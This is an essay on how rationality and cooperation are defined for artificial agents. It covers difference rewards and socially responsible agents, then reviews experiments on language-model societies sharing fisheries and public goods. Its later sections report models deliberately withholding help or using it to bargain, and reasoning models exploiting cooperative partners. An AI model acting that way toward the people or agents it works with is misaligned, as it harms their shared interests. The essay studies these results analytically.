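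Boschetti also considers agents that can restrict each other's access to a resource. They exhaust it if they regulate too little, but if they regulate too much, nobody can harvest, which economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. In his simulations with Markus Brede, the community managed the resource only if some agents regulated the rest, and the regulators got more of the harvest. All the agents would have lost if every one of them had insisted on its right to regulate.

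### Is rationality the same as performance?

Boschetti concludes that no single definition of rational behaviour fits every game. He sees three ways for a modeller to proceed. Defining rationality in advance is simple but can lead to the paradoxes of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Studying each game before choosing a definition avoids the paradoxes but takes a lot of work. He prefers to borrow a definition that worked in a similar game and revise it when it causes trouble.

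One objection is that he equates rationality with performance. He says that unless we define rationality in advance, we can judge it only by how well the agents do and organise themselves. By that standard, an agent that does well by luck is as rational as one that does equally well by careful choice. A defender of the standard model can also accept all his results without changing the definition of rationality. The rule "choose what best serves your goals, given what you expect others to do" leads to different behaviour in different games, just as "take the shortest route" leads to different turns in different towns.

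Boschetti anticipates the objection that his analysis leads back to maximising returns. He replies that each agent's result depends on what the whole community does, which depends in turn on what each agent does. This makes the best rule hard to find, but it doesn't show that the meaning of "best" has changed, as it does when he switches between an individual's return and the community's. A rule that works in one game can fail in the next, so his warning to modellers is sound even if a single definition of rationality applies throughout.

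### Incentives or built-in concern

An engineer who designs a society of programs can often choose the agents' goals as well as their rules. The engineer can therefore use either external incentives or built-in concern for the group, the two methods that Castelfranchi described in the panel report by Binmore and colleagues.

A tax of 3 per unit can lead the harvesters to take 3 each, and so can caring about the partner's earnings as much as one's own, but the two methods fail in different circumstances. Suppose the value of a unit, before anyone harvests, doubles from 12 to 24. The best total harvest is now 12. With a tax of 3, each harvester takes (24 − 3)/3 = 7, for a total of 14, and the authority would have to raise the tax to 6 to bring the total down to 12. Harvesters that care equally about both partners' earnings aim for a total of 12 without any adjustment. But if one of them meets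 a selfish partner, it ends up harvesting nothing, while a tax restrains selfish and generous harvesters alike.

Doran, another panel member, thought the right design depends on what the designer wants to maximise and for whom. Robots that collect pucks together are in a very different position from people trying to live happily. A designer may care only about how many pucks the robots collect.

### Paying agents for the difference they make

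Rewarding each learning program according to the group's total result can encourage cooperation. In a large group, however, this reward gives each program little information about whether its own choice helped, because the total depends mostly on what the others do.

*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) proposes rewarding each agent with the group's result minus what the result would have been without that agent. This is now usually called a difference reward, but the paper called it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. The calculation removes the agent's action and keeps everyone else's the same, so the designer doesn't have to predict how the others would have reacted.

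In the harvesting game, the pair earns (x + y)(12 − x − y) in total. Without the first harvester, the second would earn y(12 − y). The first harvester's difference reward is therefore

(x + y)(12 − x − y) − y(12 − y) = x(12 − x − 2y).

This is highest when 12 − 2x − 2y = 0, or x + y = 6. The second harvester's condition is the same, so the pair takes the best total, 6, in any equilibrium.

We can also write the reward as x(12 − x − y) − xy. The first term is the harvester's own earnings, and xy is the amount by which its harvest reduces its partner's earnings. If the partner takes 3, the second term works like a tax of 3 per unit harvested, but the rate changes automatically with the partner's harvest.

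The part we subtract doesn't depend on what the agent does, so anything an agent does to raise its own reward raises the group's result by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* states this for every reward of this form. But the reward doesn't determine how to divide the harvest. Taking 3 each is an equilibrium, with a reward of 9 for each harvester, but so is taking 2 and 4, with rewards of 4 and 16.

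Wolpert and colleagues tested difference rewards on a bar problem with 168 agents, each choosing one of seven nights a week. A night with x agents is worth x·e^(−x/6) to the group, which is highest when six attend. The agents learned from experience which nights paid best. The table shows the group's average weekly result in a typical case after 2,000 weeks.

| What each agent receives | Group's result |
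|---|---|
| **An equal share of its night's value** | 3.25 |
| **The group's whole result** | 6.01 |
| **Its difference reward** | 13.05 |

Agents rewarded with a share of their night's result spread out evenly, so every night was badly overcrowded. Agents rewarded with the group's whole result eventually found the best arrangement, but took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents given difference rewards.

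With difference rewards, six agents attended on each of six nights, and the other 132 all went on the seventh. An agent that moved from the crowded night to one with six agents would reduce the value of the night it joined from 2.21 to 2.18, so its reward would be negative. This arrangement produces an excellent total, but 132 agents attend on a night that is worth almost nothing. That doesn't matter for data packets or robots. If the agents represented people, the designer would need to justify maximising the total.

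### Socially responsible agents

In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Nick Jennings and his colleagues proposed building concern for society into what they called socially responsible agents. Such an agent may choose an action if the joint benefit to itself and society exceeds the joint loss. This rule resembles Stirling's comparison of gains with losses, except that it counts everyone's gains and losses together.

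Suppose both harvesters take 4 and one considers cutting back to 3. It would lose 1 and its partner would gain 4, so the rule allows the change. If both take 3 and one considers going up to 4, it would gain 2 and its partner would lose 3, so the rule doesn't allow it. As with difference rewards, the pair ends up near the best total if both follow the rule. But each agent has to estimate everyone's gains and losses on a common scale, which is easier for delivery robots with a single owner than for people.

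### Dignum's relational view

Dignum (2022), in *Relational Artificial Intelligence*, thinks designers should question the whole picture of an AI system as a separate individual that optimises its own goals. She grants that this picture is simple, applies to a wide range of situations and produces testable predictions. But she argues that it suits tasks with a clear purpose and enough information, while much human behaviour comes from habits, social conventions, quick decisions and relations of power. An AI system also changes the society it operates in, which affects how people later think and act.

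Dignum draws on two traditions that start from relationships. In Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy, a person's identity depends on connections with others, and right actions strengthen those connections. In feminist ethics of care, what is right can depend on the people and circumstances involved, and feminist critics of AI ask whose power a system reinforces. Dignum holds that the people and organisations behind machines, not the machines themselves, should answer for what the machines do.

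This is more useful for choosing a problem than for solving it. A relational designer would ask who decided that the fishery's total earnings should count, whether people who live by the water had a say, and how the rules would change relations between the two harvesters. The designer can't answer any of these questions with a difference reward. But Dignum doesn't offer a rule for how much a harvester should take. One principle she cites allows someone to break an ethical principle if doing so is more likely than not to enhance communal relationships, and a programmer would still need a way to estimate that likelihood. Her criticism of individualism also doesn't show that the standard model fails to describe choices once someone has settled the goals.

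### Language models that share a fishery

In a society of language models, nobody writes down the agents' full decision rule, so researchers must discover it by experiment. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) made an influential early attempt with GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons, so the agents can take 10 tons each every month. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses.

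Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the fishery and on similar problems about a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, with its groups lasting the full twelve months in 53 per cent of runs. Most models' groups never lasted that long. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had managed the resource for three months, the survival rate was only 33 per cent.

Letting agents talk reduced overuse by about a fifth. Piatti and colleagues also tried reminding agents what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount, which made the resource last four months longer on average. They describe this as universalisation, the moral test of asking "What if everybody does that?" However, the reminder also told the agents the exact limit, so some of the improvement may have come from their not having to calculate it. Models that were better at calculating a sustainable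 catch, or at predicting what others would take, also tended to sustain the resource for longer.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in a harder environment. Teams of five copies of a model gather apples, which grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. An apple's value and regrowth also depend on its colour and ripeness, and the agents have to discover these rules by experimenting. They play five trials of up to 400 steps each on the same map. They keep notes between trials but can't talk to each other.

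Every team eventually exhausted the apples, but agents that know a trial is about to end lose little by eating the last ones, so how long the apples last is more informative than whether they run out. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most, and only it and GPT-6-Sol clearly outperformed a simple script that ate apples as soon as it could. The other models stayed close to the script. Better play therefore seems to help here, though it doesn't solve the problem.

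Guo and colleagues also had the models keep a river clean so that apples could grow. In a mixed team, one cooperative agent kept the river clean for everyone and earned less as a result. It couldn't preserve the shared apples on its own, because others could eat whatever it left.

### When reasoning reduces cooperation

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that reasoning can make models less cooperative. In the main game, four players each have 100 points, which they can keep or contribute to a project. The experimenters double the contributions and divide them equally among all four. A contributor gets back only 50 of its 100 points, while the other three get 50 each.

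GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, contributed in 20. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o write out 15 steps of reasoning, its contribution rate fell to 33 per cent. Extended thinking made much less difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which contributed in 99 trials without it and 93 with it.

When groups then played ten rounds, those with four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average, and those with four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 took advantage of GPT-4o's contributions and earned more than it did, but groups with more o1 models earned less.

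In a single round, a selfish player should keep the points, so o1 reasoned well by the standard model. In the repeated game, a selfish player might contribute to encourage others. But Li and Shirado didn't tell the models in advance that there would be more rounds, so the models had less opportunity to reason about the future. The experiment therefore shows that reasoning can undo a habit of giving, but it leaves open whether reasoning models can learn to sustain cooperation.

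Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that newer models can reason their way back to cooperation if the rules make it worthwhile. They tested six models in four social dilemmas, and all the models defected when they played a game once, whether or not they reasoned first. This may owe something to the instructions, since the models had selfish goals. Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways:

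- **Repetition:** players meet the same partner again and remember what happened.
- **Reputation:** players meet new partners but can see their past behaviour.
- **Mediation:** players can let a third party choose for them.
- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on what each does.

Contracts and mediation worked best. In the Prisoner's Dilemma tested, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players sign a contract that makes a lone defector give the cooperator 2. Defecting against a cooperator now yields 1 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector yields 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

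A mediator can achieve something similar without payments. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both hand over their decisions, and if only one does, it defects for that player. Handing over the decision is then never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also hands theirs over. With either payments or a mediator, a selfish agent cooperates because it understands the rules. The reasons in the models' responses were mostly self-interest and strategic considerations.

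### Making laws in a shrinking fishery

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), the agents can change the rules themselves. Five agents share a fishery like GovSim's for twelve rounds. Each needs 7 units per round, and an agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings drops out for good. Agents can write laws as short programs, for example to limit catches or expel a member, and a law takes effect if a majority votes for it. Rehm ran each of eight models five times under each condition.

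When fish were plentiful, the community lasted to the end and nobody starved in 75 per cent of runs with laws, compared with 52.5 per cent without them. This difference might be due to chance, since it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrank until it could supply only 28 units per round, while five agents needed 35. Only 2.5 per cent of communities with laws succeeded in that version.

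Letting the agents reason at greater length raised the success rate to 27.5 per cent, or 11 runs out of 40. Giving them a shared reserve of 100 units, without longer reasoning, had the same effect. In all 11 successes with longer reasoning, the group expelled members, while in 10 of the 11 with a reserve it kept all five agents. Both outcomes are successes under Rehm's measure, which counts members who starve but not those the group expels. Whether longer reasoning helped the group therefore depends on whether the group includes the agents it expelled.

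### Does better reasoning help the group?

Better reasoning helps when restraint benefits the agent itself and the agent needs to work out how to achieve it. In GovSim, for example, all the fishers lose next month's catch if they take too much now. Reasoning also helps when a contract makes cooperation the best reply. It can hurt when selfish agents in a one-off game would otherwise have cooperated out of habit. Two harvesters who take 3 each by custom earn 18, but if they learn to calculate best replies and care only about their own catch, they earn 16. High consistency scores like GPT-3.5's don't prevent this, because an agent can take too much and still be perfectly consistent.

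More reasoning also doesn't help agents that have decided not to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied models that could help each other without giving anything up, and examined 8,807 of the private thoughts they wrote before acting. Some models failed because they deliberately withheld help or used it to bargain. GPT-4.1-mini rarely did either but still performed badly because it wasn't competent enough. Better reasoning might fix a lack of competence, but deliberate refusal to cooperate calls for different goals or incentives.

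Built-in concern has its own limits. In *Social Priors* (2026), groups of models trained to be prosocial made a shared resource last much longer than groups trained to be antisocial. But when one antisocial agent joined four ordinary agents that could sustain the fishery on their own, no group lasted twelve months. In one run, the antisocial agent caught 30 tons in the first month while the others took 10 each. In GovSim's lake, that would leave 30 tons, which would grow back to only 60.

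Too much concern for the group can also be wasteful. In the collective risk game run by Willis and colleagues, further contributions achieve nothing once half the group has contributed. Groups did best when about half their members had instructions to care about the group. They did worse when many more members had these instructions, because too many of them contributed. A difference reward would avoid this in principle, since an unnecessary contribution adds nothing to the group's result.

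### Are language models valid stand-ins for people?

Some researchers use societies of language models to learn about human societies. Li and Shirado named their paper after an experiment in which people who decided quickly gave more than those who took longer. They see a parallel between the quick deciders and GPT-4o, and between the slower ones and o1, although they note that psychologists still debate the human finding and that machines don't necessarily think as people do. They suggest that training with human feedback may make models generous at first, while reasoning techniques, some of which researchers developed for competitive games such as poker, may make them selfish.

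The parallel is loose. In Li and Shirado's Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated in 95 per cent of trials, o1 in 16 per cent and DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model, in 3 per cent, compared with the 40 to 50 per cent typical of people. Any one of them would be a bad predictor of human cooperation, GPT-4o because it cooperates too much and the other two because they cooperate too little. Mixing models until the average was about right wouldn't show that they cooperate for the same reasons as people or would react to changes in the same way.

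There is evidence that models often don't respond sensibly to changes in payoffs. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites an experiment in which models' contributions to a public good could stay the same even when the good returned nothing. Neither selfishness nor concern for others explains contributing in that case, because the contribution benefits nobody.

Small changes to a model's input can also have large effects. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much of a game's history models were given. In one dilemma, Llama 4 Scout without explicit reasoning cooperated every time with no history, 0.2 per cent of the time with a history length of one, 99.3 per cent with three and never with five. In Rehm's experiments, adding one sentence to the prompt could raise the rate at which agents voted for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. The approval rate for a law that expelled someone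 was 8 per cent if the preview named the victim and 55 per cent if the removal was deferred.

People are sensitive to wording too, as the "community game" and "Wall Street game" showed, so this doesn't disqualify language models by itself. Before using the models to predict anything new, a researcher could run several versions of a game on both people and models, with different payoffs, wording and amounts of history, and check whether the changes affect both in the same direction and by similar amounts. Without such a check, a simulated society of language models is evidence only about language models, which is still valuable because companies are starting to put them to work together.

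### What a modeller should state and vary

A modeller should first say whose goals count. In Wolpert's bar problem, the group's total payoff rises while most agents get almost nothing, and in Rehm's fishery, a community can succeed by expelling members. Readers can judge such results only if they know whom the measure of success includes.

The modeller should also state the standard for judging a choice rational, such as a best reply in this round, the highest earnings over many rounds, or gains that at least match costs. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi observe that language models can look irrational because researchers judge them by measures that differ from their training goals. A model trained to give answers people like may do so very well and still fail a test of expected utility.

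Finally, the modeller should describe how agents adjust their behaviour, because agents with the same goals can reach different outcomes if they adjust differently. The table shows the outcomes for two harvesters who start by taking 4 each. Harvesters who respond to their partner's last harvest choose the amount that would best serve their goal if the partner took the same amount again.

| What each harvester pursues | How it adjusts | Harvests | Earnings |
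|---|---|---|---|
| **Its own earnings** | Both respond at once | 4 each | 16 each |
| **Its own earnings** | The lower earner copies the higher, with occasional experiments | 6 each | 0 each |
| **Its difference reward** | Both respond at once | 2 each, then 4 each, and so on | 16 each |
| **Its difference reward** | They take turns to respond | 2 and 4 | 12 and 24 |
| **Its difference reward** | Both move halfway to their best response | 3 each | 18 each |

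In the third row, each harvester sees its partner take 4 and cuts back to 2. The total is then too low, so both return to 4, and they never settle. They earn no more than selfish harvesters, although their rewards are perfectly aligned with the pair's interest. A modeller might conclude that such rewards are useless after trying only this version, or that they solve the problem after trying only the last one. Changing the goals, the standard and the method of adjustment one at a time would show which of them a result depends on.
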